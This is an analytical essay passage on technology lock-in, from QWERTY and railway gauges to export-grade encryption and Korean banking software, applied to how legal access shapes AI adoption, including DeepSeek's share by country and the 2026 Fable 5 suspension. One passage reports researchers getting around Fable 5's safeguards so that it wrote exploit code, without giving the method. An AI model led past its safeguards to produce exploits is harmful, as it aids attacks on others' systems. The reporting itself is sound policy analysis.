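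David waited years before answering the critics at length in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999). David objects to their assumption that a market outcome is close to the best until somebody proves otherwise. Where network effects are strong, economic theory gives no reason to expect the best technology to win, so David thinks the critics should have to show that it did. David also calls it circular to argue that QWERTY must be efficient because firms have not replaced it, since the question is whether firms would replace an inefficient standard. Even if QWERTY's disadvantage is small today, it may have mattered more to typists on stiff manual machines.

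QWERTY is therefore a fairly good example of a small disadvantage that lasted a century, but a weak example of a costly mistake. It looks more like second-degree path dependence than third-degree.

### Video recorders and railway gauges

Sony's Betamax video recorder went on sale in 1975, a year before JVC's rival format, VHS. Admirers of Betamax say it had the better picture. But Lemire (2017) points out in *How often do superior alternatives fail to catch on?* that VHS could record a whole two-hour film, which Betamax at first could not. Liebowitz and Margolis note in Reason that many buyers thought VHS was better, and that Betamax lost despite coming first. Increasing returns probably sped up its defeat, because film rental shops stocked the tapes that most customers could play. It's hard to call the result a mistake, though, because going back to Betamax would have meant replacing a household's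 recorder and tapes for a picture that most buyers had already valued less than the extra hour of recording.

Railways offer a stronger case that the losing technology was better. George Stephenson, who built some of England's first main lines, took a gauge (the distance between the rails) of about 4 feet 8 inches from the colliery tramways of the north-east. Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose 7 feet for the Great Western Railway, and his trains were faster and steadier in trials in 1845. But Britain already had about 1,900 miles of track on Stephenson's gauge and only about 270 on Brunel's, and Parliament favoured the larger network the next year. The Great Western finished converting its lines to Stephenson's gauge in 1892.

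Brunel's wider gauge was better for speed but needed more land and gentler curves. Traders most wanted to avoid unloading goods wherever the two gauges met, and either gauge would have done that if everyone had used it. By the 1840s, standardising on the narrower one was much cheaper, because narrow track fits through tunnels and bridges built for wide track but not the other way round. A somewhat wider gauge might well have been the best choice in 1830, when there was little track to convert.

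Railways also provide one of the best examples of a quick escape from lock-in. Companies in the American South used a 5-foot gauge that cut them off from most northern lines. In 1886, over about two days, their crews moved one rail inward on more than 11,000 miles of track. They could coordinate the change because fairly few companies owned the track and all of them stood to gain, whereas millions of typists could hardly have agreed on a date to change keyboards.

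### Sixty markets in a laboratory

Each historical contest happened only once, and people can still argue about which technology was better. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, therefore created small experimental markets in which they set which platform was better. Players chose repeatedly between two platforms, and their earnings depended partly on who else had chosen the same one. The worse platform could have a head start, and in some markets it was at first the only one available, much as a less safe AI system would be while its rival was banned.

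The researchers ran 60 such markets, and none got stuck on the worse platform, even when it had a substantial head start (quoted in Marginal Revolution's blog post *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?*, 2009). They concluded that theorists worry about a danger that real markets hardly face (quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys*, 2021).

That goes further than the experiment can support. Even if all 60 markets were independent, a true failure rate of up to about 5 per cent would be consistent with seeing no failures. The result was also fragile. Heggedal and Helland (2012) repeated the experiment and at first found the same result, but it disappeared when they raised what players earned if a group failed to settle on one platform. The change did not affect which platform paid more if everyone chose it, which was the better choice for a player unsure what others would do, or the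 minimum a player was certain to earn.

Players in a laboratory also have nothing to relearn and no old files to convert, and they can try the other platform in the next round to see how much they earn. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a few people can abandon a worse product when they can see that it is worse and switching is very easy. They don't show what happens in a market of millions, over years, when switching is hard.

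### Dominant products that fell quickly

Buyers in many real markets have abandoned the leading standard. DVDs went on sale in the United States in 1997, and by 2003 Americans were renting more of them than videotapes, even though DVD players could not play tapes. Many households kept both machines, so they could watch discs without giving up their tapes.

Microsoft's DOS replaced CP/M, the leading operating system on early personal computers, in the 1980s, and Windows replaced DOS in the 1990s. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that people who moved from DOS to Windows could keep their hardware, while people who moved to Apple's Macintosh had to replace much of it. But Microsoft owned both DOS and Windows, so users who switched from one to the other were still using a Microsoft product.

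Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007 and about 3 per cent by mid-2013. Customers replaced their phones every few years anyway, and the iPhone and its imitators were visibly better at things people wanted to do.

### Which cases people study

David chose QWERTY because it had lasted. He concedes that keyboards and railway gauges are unusual because their standards were set so long ago and are still in use. Most technological systems are disrupted more often. A list of century-old standards therefore makes lock-in look more common and more durable than it is, and a list of fallen market leaders makes it look rarer.

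The evidence is also biased in favour of the winners in a less obvious way. Manufacturers spent decades improving VHS recorders and narrow-gauge locomotives, while the losing designs stopped developing. The mature winner will usually look better than the last version of the loser, even if the loser would have overtaken it with the same investment. There is also no record of products that inventors never launched because the market already seemed closed.

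A fairer test would list all the contests in an industry at the start, rate the rival products before anyone knew the outcome, and then count how often the lower-rated one won and how long it stayed ahead. The literature on QWERTY doesn't follow this method. Galbraith and Kay say the dispute has become, for some, part of a proxy war over the role of government, and both sides have picked examples that support their views.

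### What carries over to AI

These cases give little support to the idea that buyers left to themselves will stay for decades with a product they can see is much worse, though they give more support to the idea that a small disadvantage can last when the burden of switching is larger. So if one AI system were far better than another at what customers pay for, a temporary ban on it would probably not keep customers away for long after the ban ended.

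Safety is harder for buyers to judge than a keyboard's speed or a tape's playing time, and much of its benefit may go to other people. The historical disputes were rarely about safety. The closest example is the steadiness of Brunel's trains, which did not save the wide gauge. A large safety gap could therefore last as long as a small gap in speed or price, because buyers would feel little pressure to close it.

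The typewriters that Remington sold in the 1880s are long gone, but their QWERTY keyboard survived on later machines because people had learned it. This suggests that AI lock-in could come from the habits and software that people build around a model, which may outlast the model itself.

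## When governments, not buyers, settled which technology spread

Most contests in the literature on QWERTY were between legal products. In six other cases, a law, a lawsuit or government money helped decide what people could use, so these cases are closer to access politics. The results lasted for very different lengths of time, and the technology that spread was not always worse.

### Export-grade encryption

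In the 1990s the United States limited the strength of encryption that companies could export, mainly by capping the length of the key, the secret number that scrambles and unscrambles a message. Browsers for foreign customers used 40-bit keys, and later 56-bit keys, while Americans could get 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about a trillion 40-bit keys and about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many 128-bit keys. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one 40-bit key in eight days by trying possibilities on idle computers.

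Netscape, which made the leading web browser, introduced the encryption protocol SSL in the same year, and its successor TLS still protects most web traffic. A browser and a server first compare the encryption methods each supports, then choose one. US rules barred exported software from using the strong methods, so the protocol's designers added deliberately weak ones, known as export-grade. The US government relaxed the rules in 2000. TLS 1.1, published in 2006, formally retired the weak methods, and browser makers stopped offering them.

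Many servers went on supporting export-grade keys anyway. In 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, a software fault that let an attacker on the network between a browser and a server make the browser accept one of these weak keys. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) reports that internet-wide scans suggested more than 25 per cent of HTTPS servers, which run secure websites, still supported the weak method. Researchers had first broken a key of this type in 1999, and by 2015 breaking one took a few hours on rented computers. Nadia Heninger, who broke several for the study, puts the figure at 10 per cent for popular sites in her slides, *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*. Those sites had probably removed more of their old settings.

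Logjam, a second weakness, lay in the design of TLS itself. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes scans from March 2015 that covered 539,000 HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains. Of these, 8.4 per cent supported another export-grade method. For all servers with certificates that browsers trust, the paper gives 3.4 per cent in one place and 4.9 per cent in another. Of the vulnerable popular sites, 82 per cent used the same 512-bit number, which came with many versions of the Apache server software. This suggests that few of their operators chose it deliberately.

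An operator could switch off the weak methods with a small change to the server's settings, and almost no visitor still needed them, so this was hardly lock-in in the economists' sense. But few operators made the change, because no modern browser used the weak methods and they seemed harmless. David Adrian, one of the Logjam researchers, concludes in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (2016) that the export rules had weakened the protocol enough to directly harm people using modern encryption.

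Browser makers removed most of the danger in 2015 by releasing versions that rejected short keys, without having to wait for millions of server operators to act. Some badly run sites still supported weak encryption years later. *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021) graded websites on their settings. Of the sites that received an F, 29 per cent did so because they supported insecure ciphers, and at least four in five of those still supported export-grade ones.

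The weak methods endangered people who had already moved to strong encryption, because browsers and servers shared a fallback. AI models have no common fallback, so one clinic's unsafe model does not make another clinic's model less safe. Encryption researchers also knew exactly how weak a 40-bit key was, and they could count the affected servers by scanning the internet. Nobody can scan for AI models running on private machines, and no single number measures how safe a model is.

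### South Korea's banking plug-ins

South Korea wanted secure online banking while the American limits were still in force. In 1998 a government agency developed its own cipher, SEED, with a 128-bit key, and the following year the country launched an internet banking system based on digital certificates from state-approved authorities. *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011) treats SEED as a by-product of the American restrictions.

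The restrictions were probably not the only reason. Yun, Jeong and colleagues, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, say the Korean government developed and mandated SEED to protect domestic industries and promote cryptography research. Washington had also begun making exceptions for banks in 1997, letting approved institutions use special certificates that switched exported browsers to 128-bit encryption. But relying on these certificates would have left Korean banks dependent on American permission, and would not have provided the signed transactions the Korean system was designed for.

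No browser supported SEED, so banks had to supply it as an add-on. They used ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let a web page run an ordinary program on the visitor's computer, but only in Internet Explorer on Windows. In 2002 the government made the approved certificates compulsory for much online banking and shopping. After a thief used a keylogger (a program that records what someone types) to rob a bank customer in 2005, it also required banks to install security software on customers' machines. By the end of the decade customers needed a firewall, an antivirus program and a program to encrypt their keystrokes, as well as the SEED add-on.

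At first, Korea's approach was stronger than what the United States allowed most foreigners to have. A document on the wiki of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, calls it "very advanced for its time". It lost that advantage when the American limits ended. Kim and colleagues argue that by 2011 the plug-ins offered a modest improvement at best. The banks' protocols were proprietary, so outside experts could not study them as they studied TLS. The certificates were supposed to prove a customer's identity, but 98 per cent of people in a 2008 government survey kept the private key on a hard disk or a removable memory device, where malicious software could copy it. Koreans also could not bank with browsers that had since introduced better protection.

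Customers did not necessarily see it that way. Kim and colleagues surveyed 80 people who had used both Korean and foreign online banking, and 56 preferred the foreign services, mostly for simplicity or compatibility. None of the 56 gave security as their main reason. Of the 24 who preferred the Korean services, 14 did so because those services felt more secure. The sample was made up of volunteers, so it is a poor guide to Koreans in general, but it suggests that people may learn little about a product's safety from using it.

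The government tried several times to get rid of the plug-ins. It withdrew the ActiveX mandate after Kim and colleagues first presented their criticism in 2010. Two years later Anderson, one of those colleagues, complained in *I'm from the Government and I'm here to help* that the problem remained, because officials had set up a procedure for approving alternatives and were slow to approve any. In 2015 the government dropped the legal duty to use the certificates or install security programs, and Microsoft released a browser without ActiveX. The certificates lost their special legal status in 2020.

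Banks kept the software anyway, and Yun and colleagues suggest that the likely reasons were the cost and difficulty of switching. Its makers rebuilt it as programs that run permanently in the background and communicate with the bank's web page, bypassing the barrier browsers put between websites and the rest of a computer. The researchers found that 11 of 17 leading banks would not let customers log in without it. In a survey of 400 people, 97 per cent of those who banked online had installed it, and 59 per cent of all respondents did not understand what it did. They also examined the computers of 48 volunteers, mostly young men, and found an average of nine such programs on each. More than half of the volunteers had a version from 2022 or earlier.

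By then the software was itself a security risk. Yun and colleagues found 19 vulnerabilities in it, including some that would have let attackers record keystrokes or take over a computer. Its makers have since patched them. In 2023 the police disclosed that North Korean hackers had used flaws in such programs to attack 61 Korean institutions. In July 2026 South Korean authorities and four security firms disclosed another state-sponsored campaign, which infected the computers of visitors to trusted Korean websites through a program called AnySign4PC (The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit AnySign4PC via Hacked Korean Sites to Install Backdoors Without Prompts* (2026)).

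Nine of 19 Korean banks still required customers to install security programs in October 2026, more than 25 years after the American limits ended and 11 years after Korea repealed its own requirement. 임 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "은행 보안 프로그램이 해킹 통로"…이찬진 "관계부처와 개선방안 논의"* reported these figures, which a member of parliament had presented. The head of the financial regulator promised to discuss reforms with other agencies.

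This case resembles the argument about AI more closely than any other here. A foreign restriction encouraged Korea to build its own system, Korean law made that system compulsory, and the system remained in use after both had ended. But the software had to be installed on millions of customers' computers, and every bank's website, certificate and security supplier depended on it. A bank that uses an AI model on its own servers can replace it without asking customers to do anything. Korea's system was also safer at first than the permitted foreign one, so an official who compared the two in 1998 would have had good reason to choose it.

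### Light-water reactors

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed more likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Britain and France built gas-cooled reactors that used graphite to slow the neutrons, and Canada used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and lets a reactor run on natural uranium.

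The US Navy needed a compact reactor for submarines and chose a light-water design. Its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, put to sea in 1955, and two years later a reactor from the naval programme began producing electricity at a power station in Shippingport, Pennsylvania. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, the economist Robin Cowan (1990) attributes light water's later dominance largely to the Navy's early adoption and development of it. American support then spread the technology abroad. Under a 1958 agreement with Euratom, the European nuclear community, the US government offered loans and enriched uranium for American-designed reactors. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse also sold complete power stations at fixed prices, often at a loss, much as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect of firms that own a technology with increasing returns.

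By the end of 1975, light water reactors completely dominated the world market and only Canada's design survived as possible competition, according to a history by Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. Britain and France had spent 15 years promoting gas-graphite reactors, and France sold its last one, to Spain, in 1967. No law forbade the alternatives. The Navy's choice of light water and American subsidies gave the design a long lead in operating experience, which it kept even after the Navy's choice and the subsidies no longer mattered much.

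It is harder to say whether that left the world with less safe reactors. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a post on the blog Understanding Society, argues that light water blocked designs "that were both safer and more economical". *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* similarly claims that path dependence kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. Light water reactors have a serious weakness. Their fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops and melts if the cooling fails for long enough, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. Some high-temperature gas reactors can lose that heat without pumps or operators. Chinese engineers demonstrated this in 2023 by cutting off the cooling at a commercial-scale plant.

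The reactors that light water beat in the 1960s were different from that Chinese plant, though. Most of Britain's early gas-cooled reactors had no containment building, the thick shell that held in most of the radioactive material at Three Mile Island. Fuel melted at a French gas-graphite plant, Saint-Laurent, in 1969 and again in 1980. Other proposed alternatives have their own hazards. For example, some are cooled by liquid sodium, which burns in air. Light water also has a safety advantage, because in most designs losing the water slows the reaction down. A better gas-cooled reactor might have emerged decades earlier if governments had spent as much on it as on light water, but it has run too little for anyone to compare its accident record with light water's.

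Designers have made light-water reactors safer without abandoning them. The Westinghouse AP1000, which entered service in China in 2018, can cool its fuel for three days without power or operator action. Owners of older plants can't add all of the AP1000's features, but regulators have made them install backup equipment and change their procedures.

Reactors are more comparable to a whole approach to building AI than to an individual model. A nuclear power station costs billions, may run for 60 years or more, and cannot switch from water cooling to gas, whereas most companies can replace an AI model far sooner. An approach to building AI could keep attracting engineers, money and regulatory expertise after today's models are gone. Even so, AI developers can test a new approach within months, while a reactor vendor may wait a decade to see its first plant work.

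### "ITAR-free" satellites

In the 1990s American companies launched some of their satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After a Chinese rocket crashed with an American-built satellite in 1996, the companies' engineers helped to investigate launch failures, and Congress feared that this work had helped China to improve its missiles. From March 1999 Congress put communications satellites back on the US Munitions List, under the same export rules as weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). European manufacturers needed US government permission to send a satellite with even one controlled American component to China for launch.

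The French-Italian manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded with satellites advertised as "ITAR-free". China launched several from the mid-2000s. In 2004 the European Space Agency began a programme to develop European versions of components that its members had been buying from the United States. American manufacturers lost market share after 1999, although the collapse of the telecoms boom hurt them at about the same time and European rivals had already been improving.

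Some of the satellites did contain controlled parts. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex settled with the State Department over unlicensed exports of electronics, including some used in those satellites, and Thales Alenia gave up the product line. Congress had by then allowed the president to loosen the rules, and in November 2014 most commercial communications satellites returned to the Commerce Department's less strict control. The ban on exports to China remained, so there was still some demand for satellites without American parts. European component suppliers kept the skills they had acquired, and some still advertise their products as ITAR-free.

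There is no good evidence that the substitutes were less safe or less reliable. The case shows that foreign firms may redesign their products to avoid a country's parts when its rules apply too broadly. This is relevant to whether legal access steers adoption, but we can learn little from it about safety. The case also involved very few buyers, who together ordered perhaps two dozen large communications satellites a year, each after months of negotiation by specialists. By contrast, millions of people, most of whom never read export regulations, can choose an AI model in an afternoon.

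### The BSD lawsuit and Linux

Unix, an operating system from the American telephone company AT&T, was popular in universities by the 1980s. Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, had written so much of their own code for it that by 1991 they could publish a version, known as BSD, with almost none of AT&T's code. A small company, BSDi, began selling a complete system based on it. AT&T's Unix subsidiary sued BSDi in April 1992 and later added the university to the suit.

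For almost two years nobody could be sure that BSD was legal to use. In 1993 a judge refused to stop its distribution while the case continued, but the legal risk remained until the parties settled in early 1994. The university agreed to remove three files out of about 18,000 and to change some others. Volunteer projects that had built on the 1991 code then had to move to a cleaned-up version. Linux, which the Finnish student Linus Torvalds had started in 1991, reached version 1.0 in March 1994. It now runs most of the world's servers and, through Android, most phones.

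The usual explanation for why Linux won is that the lawsuit held BSD back while programmers were quickly adopting free systems. This is plausible but hard to prove. Torvalds started Linux before the lawsuit, and said in 1993 that he would probably not have written it if a free BSD for ordinary PCs had already existed. Linux also had a larger and more open developer community, and soon supported more of the cheap hardware people owned.

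Linux was also not clearly worse than BSD. BSD's admirers considered it more mature in the early 1990s, and one of its descendants, OpenBSD, has an excellent reputation for security. But thousands of companies have since worked on making Linux secure, and if BSD had won, it would have attracted those developers and more attackers. BSD also remains in use. Apple built part of its operating systems on it, and Netflix delivers video from servers that run FreeBSD.

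The two systems offered programmers much the same interface. Programmers could usually get software written for one working on the other, so people who chose the winner could still switch. Moving between language models is less predictable, because two models that both accept plain English may respond quite differently to the same prompt. The lawsuit also involved a private company's copyright, and no government was trying to favour Linux or protect the public.

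### Huawei in American networks

In October 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Most large carriers avoided it. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, according to a 2026 House Homeland Security Committee report that presents Huawei as a precedent for Chinese AI models. The federal government did little to stop them for seven years. In November 2019 the telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on Huawei and ZTE equipment, and a March 2020 law set up a programme to remove equipment already installed.

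Congress first provided $1.9 billion for this "rip and replace" programme, but the FCC approved about $5 billion in carriers' costs and could reimburse only about 40 per cent of them. Some carriers said they could not finish the work, and the FCC's chair warned that parts of rural America might lose service. In December 2024, Congress let the agency borrow the remaining $3.08 billion. By then, more than four years after the law and 12 years after the first warning, many carriers still had equipment to remove.

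The public evidence that Huawei's equipment was less safe is mixed. The American case rests mainly on the Chinese government's power over the company, since Chinese law requires firms to assist the country's intelligence services. British officials, who ran a centre to examine Huawei's products, reported in 2019 that its software engineering was poor enough to create serious risks, but they did not think Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Those defects could still expose a network to ordinary hackers, even if the Chinese government never asked Huawei for help.

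Carriers adopted the equipment while the law still allowed it, and the restriction came too late to prevent that. Once Congress decided to act, money was the main obstacle. A carrier knows which towers carry its radios and can send a crew to each one. Companies may not know which of their products contain a particular open-weight model, but they can remove it without visiting physical sites. They can also sometimes replace it with another model that fits the same software, whereas a small carrier often had to rebuild much of its network because one manufacturer's radios would not work with another's core equipment.

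### What made the effects last

| Case | What the state did | What spread | Less safe? | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-grade encryption | Limited exports until 2000 | Weak modes in web software | Yes, by design | On over 25% of HTTPS servers 15 years later | Browser updates in 2015 ended most of the danger |
| Korean banking software | US limits until 2000, then Korean mandates until 2015 | SEED and plug-ins | Safer at first, later a source of risk | 9 of 19 banks still required such software 11 years after repeal | Nothing yet |
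| Light-water reactors | Naval development and US support abroad in the 1950s and 1960s | Light-water designs | Disputed | Dominant for over 50 years | Nothing yet, though newer designs are safer |
| Satellites | Arms-export rules, 1999–2014 | "ITAR-free" satellites and parts | No good evidence | Main product line ended around 2013, some parts suppliers remain | A settlement over controlled parts, then looser rules |
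| BSD and Linux | Courts heard a lawsuit, 1992–1994 | Linux | Not clearly | Dominant for decades | Nothing, and few users want to leave |
| Huawei equipment | Warned in 2012, restricted from 2019 | Cheap Chinese network equipment | Poor engineering, sabotage unproven | Removal unfinished at the end of 2024 | Subsidised replacement, still under way then |

A good deal of the delay in replacing reactors and Huawei's radios came from their being hardware. Their owners had paid for them, and somebody had to go to each site to replace them. But the weak encryption modes and the Korean banking programs were only software, and they lasted at least as long as the radios have. Some hardware is also replaced regularly. A carrier that buys new radios every ten years or so can change supplier each time, if it can afford the rest of the network that goes with them.

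The effects of a legal mandate can continue after its repeal. By the time South Korea removed its requirement in 2015, banks had spent more than a decade building websites and procedures around the approved software, and an industry depended on supplying it. Repeal allowed banks to switch to other software but gave no bank a reason to switch first. By contrast, nobody had been forced to use Linux during the BSD lawsuit, and people who preferred BSD could return to it as soon as the lawsuit ended.

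Compatibility can help people move to a better technology or let them put off moving. Server operators left the weak encryption modes switched on partly so that very old browsers could connect. Korean suppliers rebuilt their plug-ins to do the same jobs without ActiveX, so banks could keep their existing systems and customers kept installing the software. By contrast, a common interface made it easier to use either Linux or BSD.

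How quickly people become safer may depend most on whether one owner can update everyone's copy. A few browser makers did more about the export-grade modes in months than millions of server operators had done in 15 years. The same pattern appears in the move to web encryption that should withstand quantum computers, for which the American standards agency NIST published the first standards in August 2024. *Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a million domains three times between July 2025 and March 2026 and found that Cloudflare and Fastly accounted for nearly 70 per cent of the observed deployment. Both companies run infrastructure for other people's websites and can upgrade it for them. National deadlines had little visible effect on who had upgraded. Many of the upgraded sites still supported old configurations, so even a central operator may add the safer option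 without removing the weaker one.

Central control is limited when others can rebuild what the owner removes. When Microsoft dropped ActiveX from its new browser, Korean software makers responded with programs that did much the same work outside the browser. Only hosted AI models are under this kind of central control, and a provider could also use it to make a model worse for everyone at once.

South Korea is the best evidence that access politics can have effects for decades. American export limits helped shape the design of its banking software, which has lasted since 1999. But most countries faced the same limits, and their banks generally adopted standard browser encryption. Kim and colleagues found that Korea appeared to be the only country that forced customers to install specific security software. American law may have given Korea a reason to build its own system, but Korean law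 and banks kept it in place.

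## Does adoption follow legal access?

The argument's first premise is that legal access steers adoption. It did for South Korean banks, but Korean law gave them no choice. Most people who pick an AI system have several legal options and may care more about price or quality. One test is to compare countries where American chatbots are and aren't available. Another is to look at what users did in June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two of the world's strongest models for 18 days.

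### DeepSeek's share by country

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in any of these four countries. DeepSeek's share was low in North America and Europe, and it had hardly any users in Israel or South Korea. This pattern is what we would expect if adoption follows legal access, but it is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest.

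Microsoft estimates overall AI use from telemetry, the anonymised usage data its products send back, and adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The report gives no separate method for DeepSeek's share. Microsoft probably sees much less activity on phones than on Windows computers, so its estimates depend heavily on the adjustment in countries where most people go online by phone. Russians who reach ChatGPT through a VPN, which hides their location, may also be counted in another country. DeepSeek's Russian users need no VPN, so this would make DeepSeek's share in Russia look larger than it is.

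DeepSeek's chatbot is also free, while Western companies often require a credit card for their better models. In Russia, the effects of price and legal access are hard to separate. Visa and Mastercard suspended their business there in 2022, so even Russians who get around the regional block cannot easily pay for a subscription.

Africa offers better evidence on the effect of price and marketing, because OpenAI offers ChatGPT in most African countries. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is still two to four times higher there than in other regions. It attributes this to DeepSeek being free and to promotion by Chinese companies such as Huawei, including deals to build DeepSeek into telecom services. Huawei and other Chinese phone makers also added DeepSeek to the assistants on some of their phones in 2025, so some people may use it without choosing it.

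Microsoft explains the cases of Israel and South Korea by saying that people there already had products that met their needs. South Korea has more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States. But its privacy regulator stopped new downloads of the DeepSeek app for about two months in early 2025, so legal access may have mattered there too, this time by restricting the Chinese product.

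Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and sells its models, so it stands to gain if governments conclude that withholding American AI gives markets to China. That is no reason to think the company invented the figures, but outsiders cannot check its telemetry.

The comparison supports a limited version of the premise. DeepSeek did best where the leading American services had been unavailable for years and where people had trouble paying for them. Even in those places, other services had roughly half of the market outside China.

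### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June episode looks more like an experiment, because access changed overnight while the models stayed the same. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The government learned of their report.

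The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The ban on foreign nationals covered even those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order had not barred. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout.

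That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company understood that the government was concerned about a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards for one kind of request. It did not think this justified recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people. A senior official, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said it had lost the government's trust through its conduct. Other agencies did not formally review the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the department's export control chief, told a House committee in July that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

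Anthropic later tested how much capability the Amazon technique had exposed. It found that several less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order withheld from foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese model.

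Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding. In its letter of 26 June, which partly lifted the order, the department praised "significant progress" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). When the department lifted the rest four days later, Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic on the model (Bove (2026)).

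Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, but subscribers could at first use only half of their weekly allowance on it. After that, Anthropic planned to charge for it separately.

The suspension was a mild test of the premise. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so few companies had built anything on it. Anthropic's customers could also return to the model they had used the week before, whereas a Belarusian who wants an American chatbot has no American model to fall back on.

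### What OpenRouter's users did

The best public data on how users reacted come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use models from dozens of companies through one API. It counts tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. *Quantitative Analysis*, written just after the suspension ended, used OpenRouter's daily data to calculate each company's share of prompt tokens, the tokens that users send to models.

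| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| GLM (Z.ai) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
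| All traffic (tokens) | 24 trillion | 29 trillion | 32 trillion | 32 trillion |

According to the analysis, Anthropic lost 3.1 points, mainly to GLM, the model family of the Chinese developer Z.ai. But the analysis starts from the week of the launch, when many people were trying Fable 5 for the first time. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic was down only 1.5 points. Over the same four weeks, Google lost 3.2 points and DeepSeek lost 6.8, though nobody had suspended their models. Anthropic's traffic still grew, from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week to 5.6 trillion in the last.

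The weekly figures also overstate GLM's rise by starting it at zero, apparently because they count only the newer model, GLM-5.2. The daily figures in the same analysis show its predecessor, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2 per cent of traffic. With both models included, GLM's share rose from just under 2 per cent to about 7 per cent in three weeks, which is still a large gain.

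Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within the same few days as the Fable 5 suspension, on 13 June by some accounts, and it appeared in OpenRouter's traffic on the 16th. Daily figures help to separate the effects of the two events. GLM-5.1 was already available to anyone who wanted to replace Fable 5 with a Chinese model on the morning after the suspension, but its traffic fell to 42 billion tokens that Saturday and 36 billion on Sunday, and reached only 50 billion on Monday. It rose to 231 billion on Tuesday, the day GLM-5.2 arrived. Weekends are always quieter, and GLM-5.1 may have been too weak to replace Fable 5. Still, the timing fits the arrival of a popular new model better than a move away from Anthropic.

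The data cannot show what would have happened without the order. Fable 5 might have kept attracting users, in which case Anthropic lost more than the 1.5 points to the suspension, and perhaps more than the 3.1. Or most of the launch traffic may have come from curious people who would have left anyway.

OpenRouter's customers are also easier to lose than most, because they can change models by editing a line of code and many use the service to find the cheapest one. The figures exclude traffic that goes directly to a developer's own API, through a big cloud company or through consumer apps. A company with a one-year Anthropic contract would hardly have left because of those 18 days. If the order had driven many users away, the effect should have been largest on OpenRouter, and even there it is hard to find.

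### Did the shift last?

GLM kept its gains. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* listed GLM 5.3 Flash third in the week to 7 December, with 12.6 trillion tokens. Two other recent GLM models added about 5 trillion. If the platform's total was close to the 250 trillion tokens of late November, GLM's share was around 7 per cent, much the same as at the end of June. Z.ai had already replaced the model that gained users during the suspension, and it was not among these three.

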